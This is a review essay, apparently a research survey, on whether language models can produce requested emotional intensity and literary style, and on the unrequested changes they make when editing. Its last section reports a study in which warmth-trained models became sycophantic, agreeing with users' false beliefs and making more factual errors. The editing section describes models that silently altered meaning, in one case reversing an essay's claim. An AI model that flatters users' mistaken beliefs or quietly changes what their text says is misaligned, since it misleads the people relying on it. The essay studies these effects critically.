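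Another possible problem appears in one of their examples, where the prompt was "Outdated baby food found on shelves" and the target valence was −0.56. The original trained model began "That's just disgusting to think about" and continued at some length, scoring −0.37. The improved model wrote only "Ugh, that's disturbing", which scored −0.54. Many readers would find "disgusting" the stronger word, so the longer reply may have scored as less negative because the rest of it was calmer. The subject also limits the range of fitting replies, since a delighted one would be inappropriate.

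A model with a low gain can still do well on ordinary targets. In *VA-DPO*, Kim compared the same training recipe with plain prompting of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 EmoBank test sentences. The average distance from the target was 0.138 with a plain instruction, 0.122 with four examples added, and 0.092 after training. The model with a gain of 0.26 has this same average distance. Most EmoBank targets are near neutral, so a model that stays near neutral lands close to most of them.

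Kim did not report the plainly prompted model's gain, so we don't know whether the training raised or lowered it. Another language model rated the trained model's replies as less relevant than those produced with the plain instruction (3.11 versus 3.68 out of 5), without being shown which method had produced them.

### Plain requests for stronger emotion

*Don't Get Too Excited* (Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to ordinary use. It told 12 open models, with 1.6 to 27 billion parameters, to play a character in a stated mood. The prompts described five levels of valence and five of arousal in words, such as a "very negative (unpleasant)" emotion at an "excited (wide-awake)" level. Each model then answered a neutral scripted partner, and an automatic scorer rated 250 replies. Mistral 7B followed valence best, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between requested and scored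 levels, but its correlation for arousal was only 0.17. Llama 3.2 3B was more even, with 0.68 for valence and 0.58 for arousal.

The replies tended to be more pleasant and calmer than requested. A constant shift like this doesn't lower the gain, since a model could make every text 0.3 points too pleasant and still have a gain of 1. Fazzi and colleagues also found compression. In conversations between two models, very pleasant characters often came out less pleasant than requested, and very unpleasant ones less unpleasant. Some of the unpleasant characters scored more than two points too high on the valence scale.

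The partner's tone had a large effect in these conversations. In one, Llama 3.2 played both an angry Alex, who opened with "Another disaster waiting to happen!", and a delighted Marie. Within a few turns, Alex told Marie "I love that about you". Over 20 rounds, the average difference in valence between such characters fell from 2.0 points to 0.4 for Llama and from 1.9 to 1.4 for Mistral. A requested mood may therefore fade over a long text when the surrounding text has a different tone.

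The two scales also affected each other. Llama 3 wrote its most pleasant characters as calmer than requested, while Mistral made pleasant characters more excited and unpleasant ones less excited. In people, both very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions tend to come with higher arousal. Neither model matched that pattern, which counts against the version of the bundle hypothesis in which side effects follow human correlations. However, the evidence is limited because there were only ten conversations per setting.

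Compression also appears in a model with no special training on emotional targets. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B written settings such as "formality: 2/7" for 35 attributes, and had GPT-5.4 rate the strength of each attribute in the output from 1 to 7. The average gain, measured as the slope of rated strength against requested strength, was 0.31, and the gain for anger was 0.17. These ratings call for some caution because GPT-5-mini, an earlier judge in the same study, agreed only moderately with the researchers' own ratings.

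Studies disagree on whether larger models match a requested tone more accurately. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) asked models to replace one sentence of a story with another whose sentiment matched a target between −1 and +1. The average error was 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.30 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. If the targets were evenly spread, a model that ignored them and always wrote neutral sentences would have an average error of 0.5, barely worse than Llama's. The scorer relied on a list of emotional words, so it would miss sadness conveyed through detail or pacing. In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested ten levels of anger, happiness and three other attributes, and found that larger models could be less accurate.

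None of these studies had people rate the emotional intensity of text that a current frontier model wrote in response to graded requests. Diallo and colleagues collected human ratings of intensity, from 0 to 7, but for text produced by activation steering. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) also used steering, and reports a correlation of 0.74 between GPT-4o's scores for joy and the average scores of two human annotators. This supports GPT-4o's ranking of the texts, but the correlation could be the same if GPT-4o had compressed all its scores towards the middle.

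The 2024 study suggests a better design. Researchers had GPT-4 repeatedly choose the angrier of two sentences, then turned its choices into a scale running from "Let's work on this issue together" to "I won't tolerate this madness!" Human choices on a sample of pairs closely matched the scale's predictions. A test of a current model could measure perceived emotion by having people make all the comparisons, including some with texts by human writers given the same requests.

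### Missing representation or trained reluctance?

A model might write less emotional text than requested because it has no adequate representation of strong emotion. Or it might have one, but fine-tuning has made strongly emotional text unlikely, which we can call trained reluctance.

Models can recognise differences in emotion, although a model that recognises rage might not be able to write it. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of images correlated with human ratings at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most layers of Gemma-2-9B arrange emotions much as human valence and arousal ratings do.

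Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about writing. At each step, their method computes the probability of the next token with and without an instruction such as "be angry", and then multiplies the difference:

log p(new) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary prompted output, and higher values exaggerate the instruction's effect. In the test, λ ran from −10 to 10. The slope rose from 0.17 to 0.81 for anger and from 0.10 to 0.99 for tension. The exact figures depend on the range of λ that Zhang and colleagues chose, but Qwen3-8B already had information about how to make a text angrier and used little of it in response to an ordinary request.

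The same method lowered the slope for warmth from 0.40 to 0.25 and for friendliness from 0.34 to 0.10. This may be because an assistant's replies are already warm, which leaves little room to add more, whereas fine-tuning has suppressed anger. Work on image generators suggests that training on preferences can suppress negative emotions. *Position* (2025) reports that DanceFlux, an image model trained heavily on aesthetic preferences, reliably produced happy faces on request but failed to produce most negative emotions. Two other image models followed the negative requests much better.

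Kim and Khalid's candidates came from a model already fine-tuned as an assistant, so their results can't show why extreme text was rare. Fine-tuning may have suppressed it, or it may have been rare in the original training text. Running the same sweep on the version of Llama without assistant training would help separate these explanations.

Models may also interpret points on the scale inaccurately. In the reading-level test by Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and two other models exaggerated the requested level, so models don't undershoot every kind of request. Examples of the target emotion help somewhat, raising Gemma 2 27B's rank correlation for valence from 0.53 to 0.71 in Fazzi and colleagues' test. But unfamiliarity with the scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the gain was only 0.26 even in a model that Kim and Khalid had trained on that scale.

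## Requests for beauty and literary style, as judged by readers

A program can score formality by counting nouns and pronouns, but no formula does the same for beauty. Neither rarity nor complexity, both of which a program can measure, matches what readers admire.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rarer phrases are more creative. The researchers asked 26 professional writers to rate phrases in fiction by people and by language models. A phrase counted as creative if the writer found it original and thought it made sense both alone and in context. The researchers also measured how rare each phrase's word sequences were in trillions of words of training text. Rarer phrases were more likely to be creative, but even in the rarest quarter, only about 9 per cent of ratings met that standard. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood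 gathers", although its word sequences are common. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was very rare but didn't fit its passage.

Complexity is no better as a measure of literary quality. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, calculated the reading level of 30 published texts. News reports scored at grade 12.2, and passages by novelists such as Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf at grade 7.2.

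Researchers therefore have to ask readers, who often disagree. A common measure of agreement, Fleiss' kappa, is 0 when readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the experiment described below, readers chose the better written of two literary excerpts, and kappa was 0.41 among trained writers but 0.08 among other college graduates. A majority vote among general readers thus combines very different tastes, and whose taste should count is partly a question of values.

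A request to make a text "more beautiful" is also vague. The best experiments ask for something more specific, such as writing in the style of an admired author.

### Imitating 50 authors

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared 28 writers with three language models. Nearly all the writers were students or graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie.

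For each author, the writers and models received the same prompt, which contained:

- 20 excerpts from the author's work
- a description of the author's style, prepared with the help of doctoral students in English literature
- a detailed account of what the new passage should contain

The prompt for Marilynne Robinson, for instance, called for a passage about craving a berry, a companion called Sylvie who has gone into the woods, and a statue of a woman for lost children. Both versions had to cover the same content, so readers were mostly comparing the writing.

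Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 human excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one excerpt per author, and the researchers paired these with the human ones. Readers saw the pairs without labels. To judge quality, they chose the better written excerpt. To judge fidelity, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair, and the majority decided. The experts were the 28 writers who had produced the human excerpts, and they never judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college graduates from Britain and the United States.

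In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to turn each description back into the author's passage. They left the passage used in the test out of the training data. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which was compared with the three human imitations of that author.

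A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), reports on the same writing task. It uses the same 28 experts, so it does not independently replicate their verdict, but its latest version has 516 general readers. It counts individual choices instead of majority votes.

The companion paper gives its results as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they are. It divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to AI, then:

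odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

For example, the experts' odds ratio for the quality of fine-tuned text was 1.87. The paper estimates that experts chose the AI excerpt 58 per cent of the time (p = 0.58), and (0.58 / 0.42)² is 1.91, which matches 1.87 apart from rounding. The table uses this formula to convert the odds ratios for prompted models into percentages.

| Percentage preferring AI | Prompted, majority votes | Prompted, individual choices | Fine-tuned, majority votes | Fine-tuned, individual choices |
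|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 17.3 | 27 | 62.2 | 58 |
| Lay readers, quality | 56.0 | 57 | 68.9 | 70 |
| Experts, fidelity | 28.0 | 29 | 81.1 | 74 |
| Lay readers, fidelity | 47.3 | 51 | 80.0 | 80 |

When the models were only prompted, experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 per cent of pairs. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2 per cent. The individual choices were more evenly split, because a majority vote counts a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous one. The same conversion gives a 95 per cent interval of about 52 to 63 per cent for the experts' 58 per cent, so they did prefer the quality of the fine-tuned text, but only modestly.

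Chakrabarty and Dhillon say the lay judges consistently preferred AI, which is slightly too strong. When the models were only prompted, the lay judges were almost evenly split on fidelity. Their 56 per cent preference for AI on quality could also have arisen by chance with 150 pairs, although the larger sample of general readers confirms it.

The prompted results combine three models, but only GPT-4o was fine-tuned, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Experts preferred its writing in 12 per cent of the quality comparisons when it was prompted and in about five times as many after fine-tuning. Among lay judges, the change was not statistically significant.

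### Why the two groups disagreed

The judges explained each choice in a few sentences. Lay judges often praised writing that "flows well" or was easier to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and paid more attention to the narrator's perspective, imagery and syntax.

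The experts also disliked being told what a scene meant. In one pair of passages imitating Annie Ernaux, a working-class narrator watches a wealthier girl in a restaurant. Two experts preferred the version in which the narrator admits, "I didn't know what yogurt was", and criticised the other for spelling out the class difference. A revision that made the point clearer might please many lay readers and annoy the experts, so a model can't satisfy both groups just by trying to write better.

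The experts' standards were also somewhat unstable. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon told them which excerpts came from AI, one writer worried that they had looked "primarily for just readability" and chosen the easier text over the more distinctive one.

The experiment does not show that AI writes better than the 50 authors, because the human excerpts were imitations. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the authors' own passages because readers might have recognised them, and they acknowledge that MFA writers may not be especially good at imitation. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage, since they had trained on each author's complete works and on the same kind of task as the test. The human writers received only 20 excerpts in the prompt, though they could choose authors they already knew. All three models date from 2024, so the figures for prompting may understate what current models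 can do.

### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of *The New York Times* published a quiz that asked readers to choose between human and AI passages. According to the Times's description, quoted in the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), the newspaper "asked AI to choose an existing piece of strong writing". The AI, Claude Opus 4.5, then wrote a version in "its own voice". Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and that 54 per cent preferred the AI text.

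The essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* gives the results for each pair:

| Human passage | Claude's version | Preferred Claude's |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian*: a judge says war will always exist | A grandfather explains why a church has no roof | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea*: magic can upset the world's balance | Healers teach that every cure has a cost | 49% |
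| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World*: science is a source of spirituality | Our bodies are made of matter from dying stars | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall*: concealment gives a man power | A man writes letters with several meanings | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish": a huge fish does not fight | Two people find a dead owl and bury it | 48% |

These percentages average 51, not 54. The two sets of figures may come from different dates, or the 54 per cent may count readers who chose Claude in at least three of the five pairs, since the quiz gave each reader an overall verdict. Either way, the result depends heavily on the Sagan pair, without which Claude's average falls to 48 per cent.

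Critics objected to how the Times chose the passages. *AI or Humans?* points out that Claude selected the human writing and that some of it is not especially good. A commenter on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* thought the Sagan passage was weak and noticed that Claude's version resembles a much better-known Sagan passage about the elements in our bodies. On this view, readers were comparing one of Sagan's lesser passages with an imitation of his best work.

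The passages in the quiz could also differ in subject, so readers who preferred the roofless church to the speech about war may have preferred the story rather than the prose. Another commenter chose Claude's versions of Sagan and Mantel partly out of disagreement with the claims in the human passages. The quiz is therefore weaker evidence about style than the experiment with 50 authors, where both sides had to cover the same content.

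Short extracts may also favour AI. FlowingData, a site about data and visualisation, noted that they do not require sustained coherence. One quiz-taker found the passage about McCarthy's judge disorienting without the rest of the novel, but thought Claude's church scene read like a complete miniature story. The criticism also applies, though less strongly, to Chakrabarty and Dhillon's excerpts.

*What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, an essay in the newsletter Read Max, raises a more basic problem. People tend to rate a text higher when its label says that a person wrote it, whether or not the label is true. In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a person or by AI only 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, perhaps because they took the simpler AI poems for human ones. Readers who know that one passage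 in each pair comes from AI may therefore guess which is human and then prefer that one, in which case the quiz partly measured what people think AI writing sounds like.

This effect is probably small in the poetry study, where accuracy was only 3.4 points below chance, but the AI lead in the quiz was also only a few points. A better test would be to ask one group which passage is better, without mentioning AI, and a separate group which passage a person wrote.

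### Recurring habits

Critics of AI prose complain about its habit of denying one idea in order to assert another. Three of Claude's five passages in the quiz do this, including "Ambiguity was not weakness. It was survival" and "Power is not the difficult thing. Restraint is the difficult thing".

Models also tend to write figurative language that stops making sense when examined. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* contrasts two lines about unintended consequences. Le Guin's "To light a candle is to cast a shadow" is physically true and also works as a symbol, while Claude's "A fever brought down will rise again somewhere" doesn't explain why the fever should return. A commenter defended Claude's line as a familiar idea from fantasy fiction, where illness can only move from one place to another.

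Critics also object to hints of depth that the text never develops. In the *Wolf Hall* pair, Claude's letter-writer includes a third meaning "hidden even from himself". One commenter thought this a clever insight. Another called it probably the strongest part of the passage but disliked it for that reason, because nothing before or after it uses the idea.

Some habits are harder to name. One commenter strongly disliked "The ground was cold and giving", from the owl passage. The sentence personifies the ground and joins two contrasting qualities, but the commenter felt that neither feature explained what was wrong. The commenter suggested that such tricks may impress people the first few times and then become tiresome. A quiz with one short passage per genre can't test this, because readers have to see many texts by the same model before a habit becomes repetitive.

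Some evidence of a difference between model and human writing goes beyond critics' impressions. In a small follow-up, Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 write five passages each, and expert writers compared them with fiction from *The New Yorker*. For both models, the odds that a phrase would count as creative were about half those for the human authors. With so few passages, though, the true difference could be much smaller.

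### Inability or trained preference?

Models may write this way because they can't do better, or because training has steered them towards this style. Read Max points out that the Times quiz resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People choose the better of two responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards responses with high predicted scores. A chatbot trained this way has in effect been trained to win side-by-side comparisons.

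This could explain why general readers liked the prompted AI excerpts more than experts did, if the people who rate chatbot responses have similar tastes to general readers. But general readers chose the fine-tuned excerpts even more often, 70 per cent of the time compared with 57, so the usual chatbot style is not the literary style they like best. Developers' raters mostly judge answers to questions and other everyday tasks, and writing habits that work well in those tasks may carry over into fiction.

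Commenters on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* disagreed about what causes the flaws in AI writing. One argued that they come from developers' choices and that fine-tuning on good prose would largely fix them. The essay's author replied that models do attempt metaphors and parallel structures but often fail, which looks more like a lack of skill.

Experts judged GPT-4o's writing to be much better after fine-tuning, which supports the first view. Fine-tuning was also cheap, at a median of $81 per author, including generating the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much of an author's text they used for fine-tuning and how much the model improved. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o had to learn literary prose from scratch.

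But even the smallest collection was large. At the paper's stated prices, fine-tuning on the author with the least text cost about $22, which implies roughly 900,000 tokens. The result therefore shows that adding text beyond this amount made little difference, but not whether a few pages would have been enough. The model may also have learned a great deal about each author during fine-tuning. To separate learning an author's style from losing the chatbot style, researchers could fine-tune a model on one author and test it on another. If experts liked the imitations of the second author almost as much, most of the benefit would come from losing the chatbot style.

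Chakrabarty and colleagues did look for signs of those habits, using Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. When experts compared human excerpts with prompted ones, they were less likely to choose an excerpt that Pangram rated as probably AI. This link is hard to interpret because Pangram flagged almost every prompted excerpt and none of the human ones, so it largely repeats the finding that experts preferred human writing.

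Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 16.4 per cent of the relationship between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices. Afterwards they accounted for 1.3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing clichés therefore seems to be a small part of the improvement, as we would expect if literary style involves more than word choice.

The fine-tuning results do not address every complaint about skill. Critics of the quiz said that Claude's sentences did not build an argument and that its ideas led nowhere. But the prompt told the models what each passage should contain, including its central images, and a model that follows a detailed plan for 450 words has little opportunity to make these mistakes.

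### Language models as judges of literary quality

Human readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. To find out which qualities such a model rates highly, Moëll had DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, rate 30 texts, from celebrated novels to anonymous forum posts. It put about 80 per cent of them in the correct category out of six. In its reasoning, it praised deliberate craft, depth and a distinctive voice, and often mentioned precise vocabulary.

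Moëll then tested these stated reasons by making five famous passages worse in specific ways. To test vocabulary, Moëll changed the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom" to "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger". DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of 10, and Moëll repeated the experiment five times.

| Change to the passage | Average loss in score |
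|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

Vocabulary mattered least, even though the model's output had included praise for it. A smaller test with QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, gave almost the same loss for vocabulary, 0.40, and large losses for voice and structure. The effect of voice depended on the author. A generic rewrite lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by only 0.4.

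These results suggest that the judge bases literary quality on more than impressive words. But the edits differed in size. The vocabulary version of *Beloved* replaces only a few words, while the generic version rewrites the whole opening.

Fame may also have affected the scores. When rating the original texts, DeepSeek R1 named the author or book for four of the five literary passages. Moëll argues that it can't have relied only on reputation, because it gave heavily altered versions low scores. However, a passage with a few words replaced by simpler ones is easier to recognise than a complete rewrite, so recognition could still have kept its score from dropping. Moëll did not ask human readers to rate the altered passages, so we don't know whether their scores would have followed the same pattern.

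*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared how human raters and an open-source language model scored stories on 11 qualities, without being told who had written them. Reddit users wrote 100 of the stories, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the other 100.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Model: human stories | Model: AI stories |
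|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People's ratings showed no significant difference on nine of the 11 qualities and favoured the AI stories on the other two, elaboration and authenticity. The model rated the AI stories higher on all 11. On six of them it gave every AI story the maximum score, so those scores can't be used to identify the best AI story or detect an improvement.

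The model's scores were also a poor guide to which human stories people liked. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship, its agreement with people was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. People's creativity scores were closely linked to novelty, originality and surprise, while the model's were linked most closely to elaboration. If developers used such a judge to train a model, they might get longer descriptions instead of more interesting stories.

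The study tested only one judge, and stronger models might do better. The human stories were by Reddit users, so equal ratings do not mean that the AI stories matched professional fiction. Saakyan and colleagues found evidence more favourable to model judges. On a separate set of texts, a model's novelty ratings matched expert preferences better than the rarity of word sequences did. But even the strongest models they tested had trouble spotting phrases that did not fit their context.

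### Having a style and producing it on request

Even with 20 excerpts by the author in its prompt, GPT-4o lost 88 per cent of its quality comparisons with experts. It may have failed to work out the author's style from the examples, or it may have represented the style but reverted to its usual way of writing when it produced text. Fine-tuning could have fixed either problem, so the fact that it worked doesn't show which one GPT-4o had.

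Researchers could give the original, prompted GPT-4o the same fidelity test as the human judges, showing it a passage by the author and two imitations and asking which imitation is closer. If its choices matched the experts', it would have information about the style that it was not using in its own writing. The imitations should all be written by people, because a model may favour prose that resembles its own. The authors should be unfamiliar to the model, so that it could not rely on published descriptions of their work.

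The Times quiz doesn't test whether Claude could have imitated McCarthy, because Claude was supposed to write in its own voice. Its passage with the roofless church shows only its default style.

Fine-tuning a separate model for each author also leaves the separable-attribute hypothesis untested. It shows that GPT-4o can learn to write like Atwood or like Robinson, one style at a time, but not that a single model can keep Robinson's imagery while shortening her sentences. Moëll's results suggest a useful way to test this, since the features that mattered most differed between authors. Researchers could ask a model to change a passage's rhythm but keep its voice, and have expert readers judge whether it had done both.

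## Changes in tone and substance that nobody requested

Most people who ask a chatbot to edit their writing never fine-tune it, so its default style can end up in their text. A model can make the requested change in tone and also introduce its default tone, and either change may alter what the text claims.

### Editing essays about self-driving cars

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and LLM revisions of 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and then revised the essay. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. The table shows how word frequencies changed when the prompt only said to revise the essay.

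| Type of word | Students' revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | usually under 5% | up 37 to 54% |
| Related to trust | usually under 5% | up 17 to 53% |
| Negative | usually under 5% | up 24 to 38% |
| Adjectives | usually under 5% | up 57 to 90% |
| Pronouns | usually under 5% | down 40 to 60% |

The models changed the essays almost as much when asked for what the paper calls "minimal" edits, cutting pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. But the instruction was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is not a request for light editing, so the result doesn't show that models ignore such requests.

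Asking the models to correct only the grammar changed the essays much less than asking for "minimal" edits. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the changes with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Without the expert's comments, grammar edits moved the essays' embeddings by 0.039 (Gemini) and 0.051 (GPT-5-mini). The "minimal" edits moved them by 0.347 and 0.240.

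Even a small edit can damage an argument, though. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. While editing the grammar, Claude changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", the opposite claim. It kept the conclusion, which no longer followed, and removed "perhaps".

### What a word list counts

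The emotion figures come from the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a list of English words that people associate with eight emotions and with positive or negative sentiment. A program counts the words on each list:

density = words on the list / all words in the text

change = (density after − density before) / density before

If a 500-word essay contains 20 positive words and a revision of the same length contains 28, the density of positive words rises from 4 to 5.6 per cent, an increase of 40 per cent. A rise like the one in the table could therefore mean eight extra positive words on a page. Abdulhai and colleagues did not ask readers whether the revised essays felt more emotional.

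Word lists also ignore context. If "safe" is on the list for trust, "these cars are not safe" raises the trust score. A new argument about safety would raise it too, even if the tone stayed the same. Cutting words that aren't on a list can also raise its score. If pronouns and articles made up a fifth of an essay and a model removed half of them, the density of all other words would rise by 11 per cent. This could explain part of the increase in positive words but not most of it.

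The students' revisions were scored the same way, so the models clearly did change the vocabulary more than the students did. The models used more emotional words and more analytical language but fewer pronouns, which doesn't look like a simple move from personal to formal writing. These changes may all come from the models' training as assistants. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings rewards text that most people find convincing, but they did not test this.

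### Did the argument change as well?

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among people who had the model write much of their essay than in the group without a model.

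This increase is relative, and the groups compared were not randomly assigned. Of the 55 people with access to the model, 28 used it little or not at all, and the heavy users chose to rely on it. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model do the writing. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone.

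For the essays on self-driving cars, the evidence of changed meaning comes from examples and embeddings. The models' revisions moved the essays' embeddings in a common direction, while the students' revisions moved them in many different directions. However, embeddings respond to wording as well as to claims, and van Nuenen (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from similar measurements in *Voice Under Revision*. Van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The average similarity between original and rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, and van Nuenen took this to confirm that the models had mainly changed the form. A high similarity score shows that two texts are about much the same thing, but it is poor evidence that the rewrite preserved details such as negation.

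When asked to "improve" a story, all three models used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, and chose longer words and a more varied vocabulary. The changes went in the same direction when the prompt said only "rewrite", so the word "improve" did not cause them. Asking the models to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone" made the changes 32 per cent smaller but did not reverse them. This instruction did more to stop the models from adding flourishes than to make them keep contractions and first-person pronouns.

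Some of these edits also affect content. The rewrites used fewer causal connectives, such as "because", and more abstract language. Removing a narrator's "because" may also remove the claim about why something happened. Van Nuenen had no human revisions for comparison, and an ordinary editor might have made some of the same changes.

### Losing information about the writer

Tone can tell a reader how angry or upset the writer is. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested how much of this information remains after a model polishes a message. They took messages that people had already rated for toxicity, politeness and other qualities, and asked four open models to polish each one without changing its meaning. They then used a classifier trained on unpolished messages to try to recover the original ratings from the polished versions.

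Llama 3.1 8B changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which removed both the insult and the prediction that a drunk person would be responsible. Across all the messages, the correlation between the classifier's toxicity scores and the human ratings fell from 0.83 to 0.35. The topic and sentiment classifiers did almost as well as before.

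Rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21 per cent of the tokens, but the toxicity correlation fell only to 0.76. Retraining the classifier on polished messages recovered 39 per cent of what Llama's edits had removed. Much of the rest probably could not be recovered, because messages with different levels of hostility had become nearly identical.

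The effect varied by model. Qwen3-14B changed only 10 per cent of the tokens and kept 94 per cent of the original toxicity correlation. When asked to preserve the writer's exact tone, it changed 2 per cent. Llama still changed 37 per cent and kept 64 per cent of the correlation.

Llama also made messages sound more distressed, especially those from calm writers. This raised the average level of emotion and narrowed the range. A similar narrowing appears when users request different levels of emotion. Chen and Chen used only software to assess the messages, so we don't know how much of the writer's mood a human reader would miss.

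### Training models to sound warm

Unlike an editor, who starts with existing text, a chatbot answering a question has to produce the content and the tone together, so a change of tone could affect whether the answer is right. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

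The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as if a close friend were speaking, with instructions to keep every factual detail. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. When asked whether vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat, the warm Llama 70B wrote that it was "so glad you reached out" and that many of them "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients".

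Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| Content of the user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question and false belief | 11.0 |
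| Question, false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate calculation, in which the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points. A false belief therefore added about four points. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, explains only part of why the warm models did worse. They also did worse on plain trivia questions, which contain no opinion to agree with.

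### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for such damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length.

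The most important control used the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning concise and emotionally neutral. The 2025 version included two models trained on the cold replies, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. So training on these conversations did not by itself cause the large increase in errors. But cold replies are more direct, which might improve accuracy and hide some damage from the training.

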